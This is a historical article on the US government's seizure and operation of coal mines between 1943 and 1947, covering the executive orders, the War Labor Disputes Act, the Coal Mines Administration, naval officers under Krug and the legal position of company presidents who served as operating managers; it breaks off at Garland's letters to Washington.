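# Interior Department operation of seized coal mines, 1943–1947

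## Why the government seized the coal mines

Between May 1943 and June 1947, the United States government repeatedly seized the country's coal mines to end strikes, and each time it later returned them to the companies. For each seizure, the President signed an executive order that gave control of the mines to the Secretary of the Interior. Harold Ickes held that office during the wartime seizures, and Julius Krug held it during the last and longest one.

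"Possession" meant that the government took temporary control of a mine and whatever went with it, including equipment, contract rights and money in the bank, while the owner kept title. The private company that ran a mine before a seizure, and got it back at the end, was known in the trade as the operator. In a November 1946 letter to the miners' union, quoted in *The Miners' Case and the Public Interest* (Wieck, 1947), Krug called the government "only the interim custodian of these properties". Mary van Kleeck, who wrote the introduction to Wieck's chronology, denied that the seizures amounted to nationalization, or even to federal management.

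### Coal, the operators and the union

In the early 1940s, coal powered most American locomotives, fired most power stations and supplied the coke for steel furnaces. Most of this industrial coal was bituminous, or soft, coal from a long belt of states that included Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Illinois. Anthracite, a harder coal from a small district of northeastern Pennsylvania, mostly heated homes. Roosevelt (1943) justified a seizure in *Executive Order 9393* by citing the "countless war industries and transportation systems" that depended on the mines. Time magazine reported that the country was running short of coal by 500,000 tons a week that autumn.

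The operators were numerous and often at odds. Northern and southern companies formed separate groups, though they had recently joined in national negotiations, and steel firms owned "captive" mines that supplied their own furnaces. The industry also had more mines open than normal demand required. Even in 1944, the busiest year in the figures that Wieck collected, the average mine stood idle on 30 of its possible working days. In peacetime a short strike did fairly little harm because the mines could use this spare capacity to make up the lost tonnage later, but by 1943 little of it was left.

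The operators faced a single union, the United Mine Workers, led by John L. Lewis. Coal was the most unionized industry in the country, and *Government and Labor* (Brinley, 1967) describes Lewis's control of the union as autocratic. Miners followed a custom of "no contract, no work" and stayed home if their agreement with the operators expired before a new one was signed. The strikes of 1945 and 1946 both began on April 1, the day after a contract expired.

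After Pearl Harbor, national union leaders pledged not to strike, and the government set up the National War Labor Board to settle wartime disputes. Lewis refused to take the miners' wage demands to the Board, and the union's rejection of arbitration led directly to the first seizure, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2018). Nearly 500,000 miners walked out in April 1943, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. The Otago Daily Times (1943) reported that Roosevelt told the miners coal production had virtually ceased at all but a few mines. On May 1 he ordered Ickes to seize the struck mines.

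The miners would not work for the mine owners until the owners met their demands, and the owners refused. Officials seized the mines because they believed the miners would still work for the United States, according to Whitaker, a judge of the federal Court of Claims who later decided a suit by the Pewee Coal Company, a small Tennessee operator. Ickes accordingly had every seized mine fly the American flag and post a notice of the change. A miner could now go back without giving in to his employer, and if he stayed out he would be striking against his own country in wartime. Roosevelt appealed to that loyalty in November 1943, when he called for every miner to be at his post, "ready to work for his Government" (Roosevelt 1943, *Statement on Seizure of the Coal Mines*). He also wrote that he appreciated the miners' wish to work under a contract and had therefore authorized the Secretary to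 sign one with them for as long as the government held the mines.

Government seizure helped get miners back to work, but it helped much more when the government also offered them a contract. The best record of the strikes is an appendix to Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case, in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. According to the appendix, the April 1943 stoppage ended on May 2, just after the seizure, but miners walked out again from June 1 to June 7 and once more from June 20, while the government held the mines. At the start of July, Ickes reported that 83 percent of bituminous miners were back at work but only 39 percent of anthracite miners, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *Miners Returning to Work* (1943). In 1946 the strike continued for eight days after the seizure order and ended, according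 to Wieck's chronology, when Krug and Lewis signed the Krug-Lewis agreement, a contract for the period of government operation.

### The seizures, 1943 to 1946

The end dates below are Frankfurter's. "Section 9" refers to the section on seizing plants in the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, as amended by the War Labor Disputes Act of June 1943.

| Order signed | Executive order | Legal basis | Mines covered | Possession ended |
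|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1, 1943 | 9340 | "The Constitution and laws"; no particular statute cited | Struck mines, bituminous and anthracite: most of the country's mines, apparently about 3,300 | October 12, 1943 |
| November 1, 1943 | 9393 | War Labor Disputes Act | Any coal mine with an actual or threatened strike or stoppage; no count in the order | June 21, 1944 |
| August 23, 1944 | 9469 | Section 9 as amended | One Pennsylvania company | By February 24, 1945 |
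| August 31, 1944 | 9474 | Section 9 as amended | Two Pennsylvania companies | By February 24, 1945 |
| September 6, 1944 | 9478 | Section 9 as amended | Nine companies in Pennsylvania and West Virginia | By February 24, 1945 |
| April 10, 1945 | 9536 | Section 9 as amended | Bituminous mines affected by strikes; no count | In stages, May 12 to October 25, 1945 |
| May 3, 1945 | 9548 | Section 9 as amended | Anthracite mines with actual or threatened interruptions; no count | June 23, 1945 |
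| May 21, 1946 | 9728 | Section 9 as amended | Bituminous mines with actual or threatened strikes; no count | June 30, 1947; some mines earlier |

The number of mines seized is less certain than the dates. The industry-wide orders give no totals because the two Presidents described a class of mine and left the Secretary to decide which ones to take. Frankfurter gave no totals either. The figure of 3,300 for the first seizure comes from Time's report of Ickes handing back the last of the mines. The magazine's online text prints the number as "31300", which looks like a scanning error. For the November 1943, 1945 and 1946 seizures, only the scope can be stated safely. The first could include any coal mine in the country, and the later ones could each include all of one branch of the industry.

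In the 1944 orders, Roosevelt seized individual companies by name where foremen and other supervisors were striking for recognition of a supervisors' union. The first order, *Philadelphia & Reading Coal & Iron Co* (President of the United States, 1944), covered a single anthracite producer. *Executive Order 9474* (Roosevelt, 1944) added the Ford Collieries Company and the Rochester and Pittsburgh Coal Company. A week later, *Executive Order 9478* (Roosevelt, 1944) listed nine more companies, including a steel corporation with a captive mine. Four more orders followed by September 19. Frankfurter listed all seven orders under anthracite, but the firms in western Pennsylvania and West Virginia mined soft coal. Roosevelt also told the Secretary to take "appropriate disciplinary action" where necessary but, unlike in the industry-wide orders, did not authorize him to negotiate new terms of employment.

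An episode from 1946 shows how far government possession depended on paperwork. In May, Krug had taken the Carter Coal Company's West Virginia mines along with other companies' mines. The deputy head of the Coal Mines Administration, the Interior Department body that ran the program, then issued an order ending possession of certain mines as of June 3, which raised doubts about whether the government still held Carter's. Truman settled the question on July 19 with a separate order seizing the company's mines again (reproduced in the Truman Library's *Authorizing the Secretary of the Interior to Take Possession*).

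### What the War Labor Disputes Act added

When Roosevelt seized the coal mines in May 1943, no statute authorized him to take a mine because of a strike. Section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940 let the President take a plant whose owner refused to fill a government order or give it priority, but the coal operators had not done so. He relied on his general constitutional authority and his position as Commander in Chief. Eight weeks later, on June 25, the U.S. Congress (1943) passed the War Labor Disputes Act, also known as the Smith-Connally Act after its sponsors. Roosevelt had vetoed the bill, arguing that it would stir up labor unrest, and both houses overrode him the same day. Roosevelt and Truman used the act for every later coal seizure.

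The act extended section 9 to any mine, plant or facility whose products might be useful to the war effort. Before taking a mine, the President had to investigate, and then to find and proclaim that a strike or other labor disturbance had interrupted its operation, that the interruption would unduly impede or delay the war effort, and that seizure was necessary to keep the mine running. Because the act required this finding about the war, Truman's order of May 1946 still declared that the country required coal for the war effort, nine months after the fighting had stopped. The order, printed in full in the Truman Library's *Authorizing the Secretary of the Interior to Take Possession*, also cited the needs of an economy in "transition from war to peace".

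Congress also required a seized mine to keep the terms of employment in effect on the day of the seizure unless the War Labor Board changed them with the President's approval. Either the government agency operating the mine or a majority of the mine's employees, directly or through their representatives, could ask the Board for a change. The owners could not, although they would have to operate under any new terms when they got the mine back.

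Anyone who encouraged or directed a strike in a seized mine, or paid benefits to the strikers, faced a fine of up to $5,000, a year in prison, or both. A miner who only stopped work committed no offense, so the penalties fell on leaders and organizers, and the government still had to persuade the miners to work.

The most consequential limit was on how long the government could keep a mine. It had to return each one "as soon as practicable", and no later than sixty days after the mine recovered the productive efficiency it had before the seizure. Congress also applied the rule to mines the government already held, so it governed the end of the first seizure. The deadline depended on output, regardless of whether the miners and operators had settled their dispute, and this caused trouble almost at once in October 1943. Ickes returned the last mines while publicly asking whether the War Labor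 Board had approved a new contract yet. Frankfurter dated the next stoppage from October 12, the day government possession ended, and Roosevelt seized the mines again twenty days later.

The sixty-day rule did not keep possession short either. The government held mines for more than seven months from November 1943 and for thirteen months from May 1946. Congress did not specify in the act who would decide when a mine had recovered its efficiency. Roosevelt's 1944 orders started the sixty days from the Secretary's determination, so the official holding the mines decided when the period began. The 1946 order dropped this provision and returned to the act's wording.

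What finally ended possession was a different clause. Under the act, the President's power to seize mines stopped once he proclaimed the end of hostilities, and his authority to operate mines already seized stopped six months later. Truman's proclamation took effect on December 31, 1946. Six months from that date is June 30, 1947, and the United States Code's *War Labor Disputes Act* (2010) omits the act as having terminated on that schedule. (The National WWII Museum's account has the act expiring in the fall of 1945, which cannot be right, since Truman seized the soft-coal mines under it the following May.)

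The law set a deadline for ending the last seizure whether or not anyone consented, but nobody had planned for the seizure to last that long. In September 1946 the Coal Mines Administration brought operators and miners together to negotiate a contract that would allow the government to return the mines, but the southern operators rejected terms that the northern operators were willing to discuss. In November Krug proposed returning the mines by mid-January even if the two sides had not agreed, and Lewis rejected the plan.

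### The clause that left managements in place

In every order in the table, the President directed the Secretary to operate the mines, or arrange for their operation, in whatever manner he deemed necessary, but to let the existing managements keep their managerial functions "to the maximum degree possible", so far as the purposes of the seizure allowed. The wording is nearly the same in the passages Whitaker quoted from the first order, of May 1943, in the wartime anthracite order (the Truman Library's *Executive Order 9548*), and in Truman's order of May 1946.

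Keeping the existing managers made practical sense because the Interior Department had no staff who could run thousands of mines, and the stated aim was to produce coal, which those managers already knew how to do. But neither President listed the managerial functions he had in mind. Hiring, prices, safety and spending are all managerial, and decisions about any of them could conflict with the aims of a seizure. A company president could read the clause as a promise that he would go on running his business, while the Secretary of the Interior could read it as an instruction to use his full authority lightly.

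Events at Pewee's mine gave some support to both readings. Whitaker found that during the 1943 seizure the company chose where to dig, sold coal to any buyer at any price it could get, and banked the proceeds itself, with one exception over employee benefits. He also found that it was subject to government control and direction throughout. In *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*, the United States Court of Claims considered the three later seizures of the mine and described the government as having possession "in a technical sense". Van Kleeck thought that across the industry the federal administrator had become "a kind of chief personnel manager", with the owners' authority over policy always in the background.

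The orders did not settle who was in charge of a seized mine. The government official could give any order but seldom did, while the company president made the daily decisions but could be overruled on any of them. This mattered little while both wanted to produce the same coal, but it became important when they disagreed about what miners should earn, whether a mine was safe to enter, or who should cover the losses from a bad year.

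## The federal officials above the mines

On April 10, 1945, Roosevelt signed the order to seize the soft-coal mines, and Ickes took possession of them the same day. One of Ickes's agents telegraphed the Pewee Coal Company in Tennessee that day and asked it to open for work at the usual hour on Thursday, April 12. The telegram, which the United States Court of Claims printed, said a letter would follow. The letter told Pewee's president that Ickes had designated him operating manager for the United States and that he had ten days to decline.

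A President's decision could reach a single mine within hours, although the formal chain of command had as many as three levels of officials between the Secretary and the operating manager. Ickes set out this chain in the Regulations for the Operation of Coal Mines Under Government Control. He first issued them in 1943, and they stayed in force, with small changes, until 1947.

| Level | Who held the post in 1943 | Powers on paper |
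|---|---|---|
| Secretary of the Interior | Harold Ickes | Took possession of mines, issued the Regulations, designated operating managers |
| Coal Mines Administrator | Ickes again, from July 27 | All of the Secretary's powers over the operation of the mines |
| Deputy Administrator | A deputy whom the court did not name | The same powers, under the Administrator's supervision |
| Regional manager | Eleven officials, normally the heads of existing coal field offices | Supervised every operating manager in a region and could give orders on production, sales and finance |
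| Operating manager | Usually the company's own president | Ran the mine day to day, subject to orders from every level above |

Ickes barred operating managers from committing the government to any expense without a specific order from the Administrator. Neither they nor the regional managers could sue on the government's behalf without one. If a company refused to consent to something an operating manager wanted to do, he had to report the refusal through the regional manager to the Administrator and wait for the Administrator's direction. Routine paperwork took the same route. Each operating manager listed the property under his control, the regional manager sent the list to Washington with any corrections, and a revised copy came back to the mine.

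### How Ickes assembled the Coal Mines Administration

When Roosevelt handed Ickes the mines in May 1943, Ickes had no agency for running them, but he did have one for managing the coal supply. He had coordinated solid fuels since November 1941, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Solid Fuels Administration for War*, and an executive order of April 19, 1943, had just turned his office into the Solid Fuels Administration for War. The agency gave directives to coal companies, decided when and where coal should be rationed, and recommended price changes to the Office of Price Administration, according to a wartime directory of federal agencies reproduced in ibiblio's *Department of the Interior*. Ickes could therefore give coal companies some orders whether or not the government had seized their mines.

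Ickes appears to have handled the seizure from that office at first. When the Texas publisher Amon Carter telegraphed him that May, he replied on the letterhead of the Solid Fuels Administration for War (1943) and signed as its head. He promised to do his best with "the coal problems which the President has assigned to me", but added that the War Labor Board had exclusive jurisdiction over a new contract between Lewis and the operators. Ickes therefore had no control over the dispute that had closed the mines.

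Ickes created the Coal Mines Administration on June 29, almost two months after the seizure, when miners had already walked out of the seized mines twice. He staffed it from the Interior Department's Bituminous Coal Division, which would close on August 24, when the law behind it expired. The Division had set minimum prices for soft coal and enforced fair marketing rules, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. Its employees knew the coal companies well, but mainly as sellers of coal.

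On July 27 Ickes named himself Coal Mines Administrator. Order 1847, which he issued the same day, allowed the Administrator to use all of the Secretary's powers over the mines, and allowed the Deputy Administrator to use them under the Administrator's supervision. Ickes already had these powers as Secretary, so the order mattered mainly because his deputy could now sign orders to any seized mine with the same legal effect as his own.

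The new body was formally separate from the Solid Fuels Administration, but the two overlapped heavily, and Ickes headed both. When the Bituminous Coal Division closed, its field offices passed to the Solid Fuels Administration, although the Regulations still described them as the Division's offices. Anyone who thought a regulation was holding back production had to apply to the Solid Fuels Administrator for a waiver.

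By the third industry-wide seizure, in 1945, Ickes had stopped using a separate agency. Solid Fuels Administration employees did the work under the name Coal Mines Operations, according to the National Archives. The directory on ibiblio lists Charles J. Potter as Deputy Solid Fuels Administrator in that period. The deputy who wrote to mine operators in 1943 and 1944 is harder to identify because the United States Court of Claims quoted his letters but gave only his title.

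This makeshift organization suited Ickes's stated aims. In June 1943 he told the House Ways and Means Committee that the government had no desire to nationalize coal. He said he hoped its operation of the mines would be "exceedingly brief", as a report in Papers Past, *Coal Production in U.S*, put it, but admitted that he had no reason to expect this.

### Eleven regional managers

The regional managers were the only federal officials in the chain who worked near the mines. Ickes's order, which Whitaker quoted in Pewee's first case, gave them "full powers of supervision and direction" over the mines in their regions. Where necessary, they could tell a company how much coal to produce, where to sell it and how to arrange its finances. If a company would not cooperate, a regional manager could issue instructions immediately and report to Washington afterwards.

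Each of the eleven regional managers had far too many mines to supervise closely. If the government held about 3,300 mines in 1943, the probable figure from Time, they averaged 300 each. The average was probably somewhat lower, because the 3,300 seems to include anthracite mines and the eleven were "Regional Bituminous Coal Managers". It could also have been much higher. Sobocinski (2021), in *Winning Hearts and Mines*, puts the number of soft-coal mines in 1946 at more than 8,000, which would be over 700 for each of eleven managers.

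Even with 300 mines, a manager would have had to visit nearly two every day to see each one during the five and a half months of the first seizure. He had an office staff to help him, but their experience was in prices and sales. Judging by the files the National Archives lists for the office in Altoona, Pennsylvania, for example, its staff had corresponded with coal producers and reported violations of the rules on mine operation and coal sales since 1937.

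Pewee's experience fits these numbers. During the first seizure the company ran into a fault, a break in the coal seam that made mining unprofitable. Whitaker thought the company had also been mining badly. The approved method was to drive the main tunnel to its full length and then work back toward the entrance, but Pewee took out coal as it went in. It left pillars too weak to hold up the roof, which caved in. An experienced mining official with real control of the property might have intervened. Whitaker found that Pewee decided whether to continue through the fault without any "counsel, advice or directions" from the government.

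Letters from the second seizure show that senior officials in Washington gave the orders, even on fines of a few dollars. In November 1943 Pewee's president, Frank Garland, wrote to Ickes proposing to fine his Tennessee miners a dollar a day for having been on strike that month, and asked for instructions. Ickes's office referred the letter to the Deputy Administrator, who replied 26 days after Garland wrote. He told Garland not to fine anyone for striking between November 1 and the day Garland received the government's employment instructions of November 20, but to enforce fines strictly for any strike after that.

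On November 26 Garland asked Ickes for about $5,000 by December 1 to cover wages and supplies, and warned that the mine would keep losing money unless the government raised the ceiling on coal prices. The United States Court of Claims found that the government sent no advance and took no other action. Ickes could not have raised the ceiling himself. That power belonged to the Office of Price Administration, and the Solid Fuels Administration could only make recommendations to it.

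The regional manager plays no part in this correspondence. Garland wrote straight to Washington even though the Solid Fuels Administration had a field office in Knoxville, where Pewee had its headquarters. The deputy also wrote directly to the mines. On December 1 he asked Garland for an overdue form, and in January 1944 he sent the operating managers of all the soft-coal mines in that seizure the same rulings on pay and told them to comply immediately. This was practical because the government wanted mostly the same things from every mine. It could mail one set of pay rules to thousands of mines, but advice on a weak roof had to come from someone who had seen it. One company's records cannot show what regional managers did elsewhere, and those managers may have been busier where a company resisted.

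### What the Interior Department knew about mining

Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's Secretary of Labor, told interviewers for Columbia University's oral history collection that the "Bureau of Mines didn't know how to run coal mines". The Bureau estimated the country's coal reserves and drew up safety codes, she said, but only people who had grown up in the trade could run a mine. She thought the risk of accidents alone made a sudden government takeover "perfectly preposterous".

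Perkins was describing an event from March 1933, although her remark could easily be mistaken for a comment on the wartime seizures ten years later. On another page of the Columbia University transcript, she placed it within the first two weeks of Roosevelt's presidency, when thirty or forty desperate coal operators came to see him. The operators themselves proposed that the government take over the country's coal mines and run them, because private enterprise never could (Columbia University). Roosevelt passed the matter to Perkins and Ickes. Within a few weeks, they and their advisers had agreed that it was "a crazy idea", partly because nobody could work out a fair price for the mines in an emergency.

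Perkins recalled the Bureau as part of the Interior Department in 1933, but it belonged to the Department of Commerce from 1925 until April 1934, according to the directory on ibiblio. The mistake does not affect her main point, which was about what the Bureau's experts could do.

Her account is still useful for understanding 1943, because Ickes had already studied a federal takeover of the mines and rejected it. Roosevelt's 1943 request avoided both main difficulties, because the owners kept title and the managers kept their jobs. The Bureau had gained some relevant experience since 1933. Congress gave it the power to inspect coal mines in 1941, and it had examined about 2,500 by the time of the directory. But learning to recognize dangerous mines had not necessarily taught its inspectors how to manage a mine, and Ickes drew the staff of the Coal Mines Administration from the price regulators,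 not from the Bureau.

### The Navy under Krug

In May 1946, Krug kept most of Ickes's paperwork but changed the officials. His May 22 letter to company presidents repeats much of Ickes's letter of November 1943, often word for word, but adds that he had made Vice Admiral Ben Moreell Deputy Coal Mines Administrator, with "full authority to act on my behalf". A president who did not want to serve as operating manager now had to tell Moreell instead of Ickes.

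This added little in law, since a deputy had been able to use the Secretary's powers since Order 1847. But Krug handed over the work more openly than Ickes had. Ickes had kept the Administrator's title for himself, while Krug later gave it to Moreell, who then had complete charge of the program, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *ADM Ben Moreell, CEC, USN*.

Moreell was a civil engineer who had spent his career in Navy construction. From 1937 to 1945 he ran the Navy's Bureau of Yards and Docks, which oversaw more than $10 billion of construction and a network of over 900 bases and stations. He also founded the Seabees, the Navy's construction battalions, which grew to about 250,000 men. The Navy originally planned to put a combat officer in command of each unit, with an engineer under him in charge of construction. Moreell thought this division of authority would fail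 and persuaded the Secretary of the Navy to let engineers command.

In October 1945, after strikes had shut down much of the oil industry, Moreell took over 49 refineries and four pipelines under an executive order. He set up a Naval Petroleum Plants Office, restored full production and stayed in charge until April 1946, a month before Krug needed him for the coal mines. (Sobocinski writes that Truman, then a senator, called on Moreell to negotiate with striking refinery workers in 1943. The Command's biography dates his work on the refinery strikes to 1945 and describes his earlier oil assignment as speeding up the construction of aviation fuel plants.) None of this work had taught him to mine coal, but he knew how to run a very large organization and had just run one that took over private plants to end a strike.

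The Navy promoted Moreell to full admiral in June 1946. He retired on September 30, and the next day a New York construction company elected him its president. By early 1947 the Coal Mines Administrator was a naval captain, N. H. Collisson (spelled "Collison" in Time). Senator Homer Capehart of Indiana wrote to Krug to ask when the mines would go back to their owners. Krug was touring the Pacific, so Collisson replied that the owners did not want to negotiate until the Supreme Court had decided the contempt case against Lewis and Congress had dealt with new labor laws.

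Navy personnel also staffed the organization below Moreell and Collisson, which the National Archives calls the "Coal Mines Administration--Navy". Truman's order let Krug act through any "public or private instrumentalities or persons" he chose (Truman Library). Roosevelt's order of May 1943 contained the same phrase, so in principle Ickes could also have used naval officers, barring any legal objection to putting them in civilian posts. The Solid Fuels Administration remained separate under Krug and corresponded with the Coal Mines Administration about the seizure. Truman abolished the Solid Fuels Administration effective June 30, 1947, the day the government gave up the last mines.

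The Archives gives no figure for how many naval officers served. It mentions an administrator, an executive officer, a general counsel and area offices in its list of surviving files, along with 63 feet of correspondence with coal companies and unions. The correspondence suggests that the officers worked mainly by letter, as Ickes's deputy had. Civilians also seem to have kept some of the regional work, since the Altoona field office of the Solid Fuels Administration held Coal Mines Administration records from 1945 and 1946.

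It is uncertain whether a naval officer ever ran a mine. The Regulations allowed the Administrator to bring in an outsider as operating manager if a company refused to cooperate. The most likely place to find an example is the Carter Coal Company, whose mines Truman seized twice. The Archives keeps a separate set of records on "government operation" of that company, which suggests that federal officials were more closely involved there than usual, but the description of those records does not identify who ran the mines.

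The Navy's arrival changed little at Pewee. The United States Court of Claims found that the government sent printed instructions to follow the Krug-Lewis agreement, which raised Pewee's spending on vacation pay and on welfare and retirement benefits by $3,065.48 over thirteen months, but otherwise let the company's president run the business. A fire closed the mine for about five of those months, and the court's list of government actions there includes no order about the fire.

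### Admiral Boone's medical survey

The best-documented work that naval officers did in the coalfields was a national survey of medical care, sanitation and housing in coal areas, which the government had promised the miners in the Krug-Lewis agreement. Moreell asked for Rear Admiral Joel Boone, a Navy doctor who had treated three presidents, and let him plan the survey as he liked. According to Sobocinski, Boone's only orders were to keep the Coal Mines Administration informed and to make it "look good".

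Boone could not visit every mine, so he chose a sample of 260 in 22 states, about 3 percent of the total. He concentrated on the six states where some 80 percent of soft-coal miners lived. He divided the country into five areas and sent a naval team to each. Each team had a medical officer in charge, an engineer who knew about housing, a specialist in recreation and welfare, and a chief yeoman as clerk. One of the Navy doctors on the survey, Commander Julius Amberson, had been a mining engineer before he turned to preventive medicine. Russell Lee and his wife, Jean, took photographs.

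The program had at least 21 naval officers. The five teams had fifteen officers and five enlisted clerks, and the other six officers were Moreell, Collisson, Boone and three others at Boone's headquarters. This count excludes the area offices and the rest of the Washington staff.

Boone sometimes went underground himself. At one mine a local union leader criticized the conditions at length, then admitted he had never been down it. Boone threw him a pair of dungarees, threatened to report him to Lewis and took him below, where Boone found clean tunnels, good ventilation and what he called "almost a model mine". The story comes from Boone, and it is not a basis for judging the industry. But it shows that an investigator could check what people said about a mine by going into it, which a regional manager with 300 mines usually could not do.

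The survey group sent its 244-page report to the Interior Department in March 1947. It recommended prepaid medical and hospital care, better hospitals and sanitation, and wash houses that the operators would build and maintain for their workers. The government still held the mines, and the Administrator had formal power to order improvements of this kind, though Boone could only recommend them. But the government was due to return the mines within months, and an order to build would have raised the question of who should pay.

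Even so, the recommendations had some effect. Lewis told Boone that he had ordered another 25,000 copies of the report, although it criticized the union as well as the companies. Sobocinski credits the report with thirteen new hospitals in the southern Appalachians, new wash houses, and general improvements in safety and first aid. He does not separate the survey's influence from that of the miners' new welfare fund, which came out of the same agreement and also paid for medical care.

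## Company presidents as operating managers

Federal officials sent their orders for a seized mine to its operating manager, who in most cases was the company's own president. He kept his office, staff and position at the company while taking on a second job for the United States. In the oath Ickes had managers swear in May 1943, the mine ran "exclusively for the United States", but under the Regulations he issued later that month, the manager remained the company's agent in nearly everything he did. Judges were still trying to resolve this difference in the 1950s.

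### How a president got the post

Judge Riley (1945), in *Stanton v. Ruthbell Coal Co*, a case before West Virginia's highest court, described one of the first appointments. On May 1, 1943, Ickes telegraphed C. W. Craig, president of the Ruthbell Coal Company, and made him operating manager of the company's mine. Federal control of the mine took effect on May 12.

In his order of May 1, Ickes appointed the president of each company on an attached list as operating manager. Pewee's president accepted by taking an oath, which Whitaker quoted in full. In it, the president promised to serve the United States and to "devote myself to the task of producing coal". He declared that he was flying the American flag to show whom the mine was working for, and that all its employees, himself included, were serving their country.

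After receiving the manager's oath, Ickes issued a certificate of appointment with instructions that fit together poorly. The manager was to follow the company's customary procedures, honor its contracts, and pay the mine's bills from the company's funds and credit. He was also to tell banks, creditors and anyone else holding the company's money that the government now possessed the rights to it, even though he would still be using that money to pay the bills.

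In the November 1943 seizure, Ickes treated a president's silence as acceptance. He signed an order on November 1 naming the presidents as operating managers, and at about the same time Pewee received a telegram telling it to keep operating as before. The next day Ickes wrote to each president, allowing ten days to decline, as he did again in 1945. Garland never declined, so he became a federal operating manager, and he became one the same way in 1945 and 1946. The United States Court of Claims recorded no oath in any of these three seizures.

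In his letter, Ickes addressed each president as "a loyal and patriotic American" and asked him, as his first federal task, to make every effort to get his company's striking miners back to work on the existing terms. Krug reused the letter in 1946 but shortened the description to "a loyal American".

Treating silence as consent was convenient when there were thousands of mines to restart, but silence was weak evidence that a president had agreed to anything. Ralph Fox owned a mine in Monongalia County, West Virginia, with about fifteen workers. The government made him its operating manager on August 3, 1946, but the federal judge in *Fox v. Krug* (Baker, 1947) found that he never agreed to serve. More than three weeks after the appointment, Fox telegraphed Moreell asking to be released, in words that a representative of the Coal Mines Administration had dictated to him. He kept running the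 mine for another four months, until naval officers removed him in January 1947.

The manager also had to put up the flag and the notice. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co*, a Supreme Court case about the first seizure, Justice Black (1951) wrote that the placards of May 1943 read "United States Property!" He thought the government had used them and the flags to convince operators, miners and the public that it really meant to take over. Ickes prescribed a calmer poster that November, which stated only that the government had taken possession of the company's mines.

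Around June 1, 1946, a government representative mistakenly told Fox that Krug had seized his mine, and had a notice posted there. In late July the representative returned, explained his mistake and took the notice down. Krug actually seized the mine about a week later, and the notice went up again.

### The manager's two masters

Ickes issued the Regulations on May 19, 1943, so the first managers worked for eighteen days with little guidance beyond an order, an oath and a certificate. Under the general policy in section 801.5, the government would control a mine only as far as maximum production required. A company that cooperated would carry on "in the regular course of business", subject to government directions. Because the owner kept title, the government would assert only the rights it needed to maintain coal production. Riley took this to mean that federal control would be nominal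 unless production required more.

Under section 801.15, the Administrator would ordinarily appoint the officer who had been in charge of a company's operations as operating manager, the government's representative at the mine. That officer would keep his company position. The company could ask the Administrator to appoint another of its own people instead. If a company was in receivership, the receiver would normally take the post. If a company would not cooperate, the Administrator could appoint an outsider.

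In section 801.16, Ickes required the manager to recognize his responsibilities to the government and obey the Administrator's orders, but treated him as the company's agent whenever he did something he could have done for the company without a seizure. That covered almost everything involved in running a mine, such as hiring a foreman, buying roof timbers or selling coal. The manager's federal duties were mostly carrying out specific orders, keeping separate books and sending in forms.

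A lawsuit over a miner's death tested this wording. Ernest Stanton was on his third day of work at Ruthbell's mine in August 1943 when a rock fell from the roof and fatally injured him. The assistant foreman who had hired him had seen the rock, and a crack beside it, a few minutes earlier. Stanton's estate sued the company, which argued that it owed nothing because the government had completely controlled the mine and had been his employer. The trial judge refused to hear this defense, and a jury awarded the estate $6,500.

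Riley rejected the defense too. He relied on the passages in the Regulations that said a company's officers and employees remained its agents and the company could be sued as before. He also noted that if the company won, nobody would have to answer for the death, because the United States had not consented to be sued and Ruthbell had not joined the state's compensation fund for injured workers.

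Ickes could have followed the precedent of the First World War, when the United States took over the railroads and required their managing officials to cut ties with their companies and work only for the federal Railroad Administration. A person injured by a train could also sue the federal Director General of Railroads. Riley used the comparison to show how much less control the government had taken over the coal mines.

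In *Government Seizures in Labor Disputes*, a law review article on how to handle future strikes, Willcox and Landis (1948) favored a partial return to that model. They argued that the government should stop naming a company executive as its manager, because workers might well see the arrangement as a sham that let the same employer profit from their labor at the same wages. They proposed replacing only the top executive, with someone who had no connection to either side. They conceded that installing a complete hierarchy of officials in a business that had to keep running was "certainly highly impracticable". They were worried about peacetime, when a flag and an appeal to patriotism might carry less weight than they had during the war.

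Under the same section 801.16, a manager was not an officer or employee of the United States for the purposes of the federal personnel laws. Ickes went further in his order on regional managers, which Whitaker quoted, writing that operating managers, company officers and miners would all serve on behalf of the United States but "shall not be officers or employees of the United States". They were therefore not on the federal payroll and had no civil service protection.

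The Administrator could also end an operating manager's appointment at his discretion by giving him notice. Formally, this removed the manager only from his federal post, because his company position came from the company. The Supreme Court nonetheless gave the power great weight in its 1947 decision against the miners' union. The union had pointed out that the private managers remained in place with much the same functions. The Court answered, in a passage that Whitaker later relied on, that the government could remove them and so had "retained ultimate control".

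Under Section 801.17, the manager ran the company by its established policies and performed any special duties the government assigned. He could sign papers under his company title or as "Operating Manager for the United States", whichever was more convenient. Under either title, he could not commit the government without a specific order. The mine did not operate at the government's risk or expense, or for its account, unless the Administrator had said so in writing.

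Willcox and Landis cited an amendment to the Regulations, apparently that of July 29, 1943, as the source of the rule on binding the government. If that date is right, managers had been telling banks for almost three months that the government possessed their companies' money before Ickes made clear that the government was not responsible for what the managers did with it.

### When a company withheld its consent

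A company's internal limits on a manager's authority stayed in force during a seizure. For example, if the company's board had to approve any large purchase and the government wanted the mine to buy an expensive pump, the manager first had to ask the board. If it agreed, he bought the pump with company money as usual.

If the board refused, the president could not proceed on his authority as federal operating manager. He had to report the refusal and wait for the Administrator's direction, for which Section 801.16 set no deadline.

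This gave a company's directors the power to delay, but not to veto. The Administrator also had a financial reason to let a refusal stand unless production was at stake. A company could reserve the right to claim for damage caused by one of his specific orders, but it had much less to complain about if he had ordered nothing.

The procedure had little application at Pewee. Garland owned 30 percent of the stock and, with the other shareholders' assent, had complete charge of the company. He was also president of the Garland Coal Company, which sold Pewee's coal on commission. By November 1944, Pewee owed that firm $40,779.61 and Garland himself $8,551.20 in back salary. Garland therefore represented the United States at a mine where he was the leading shareholder and one of the larger creditors. Any federal money that reached Pewee's accounts would have helped him personally, which is relevant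 when reading his letters to Washington.

### Garland's letters to Washington

Garland opened his letter of November 20, 1943, with the words "As operating manager for the Government". He recommended running the mine just as he would for its private stockholders and asked for instructions on two points.

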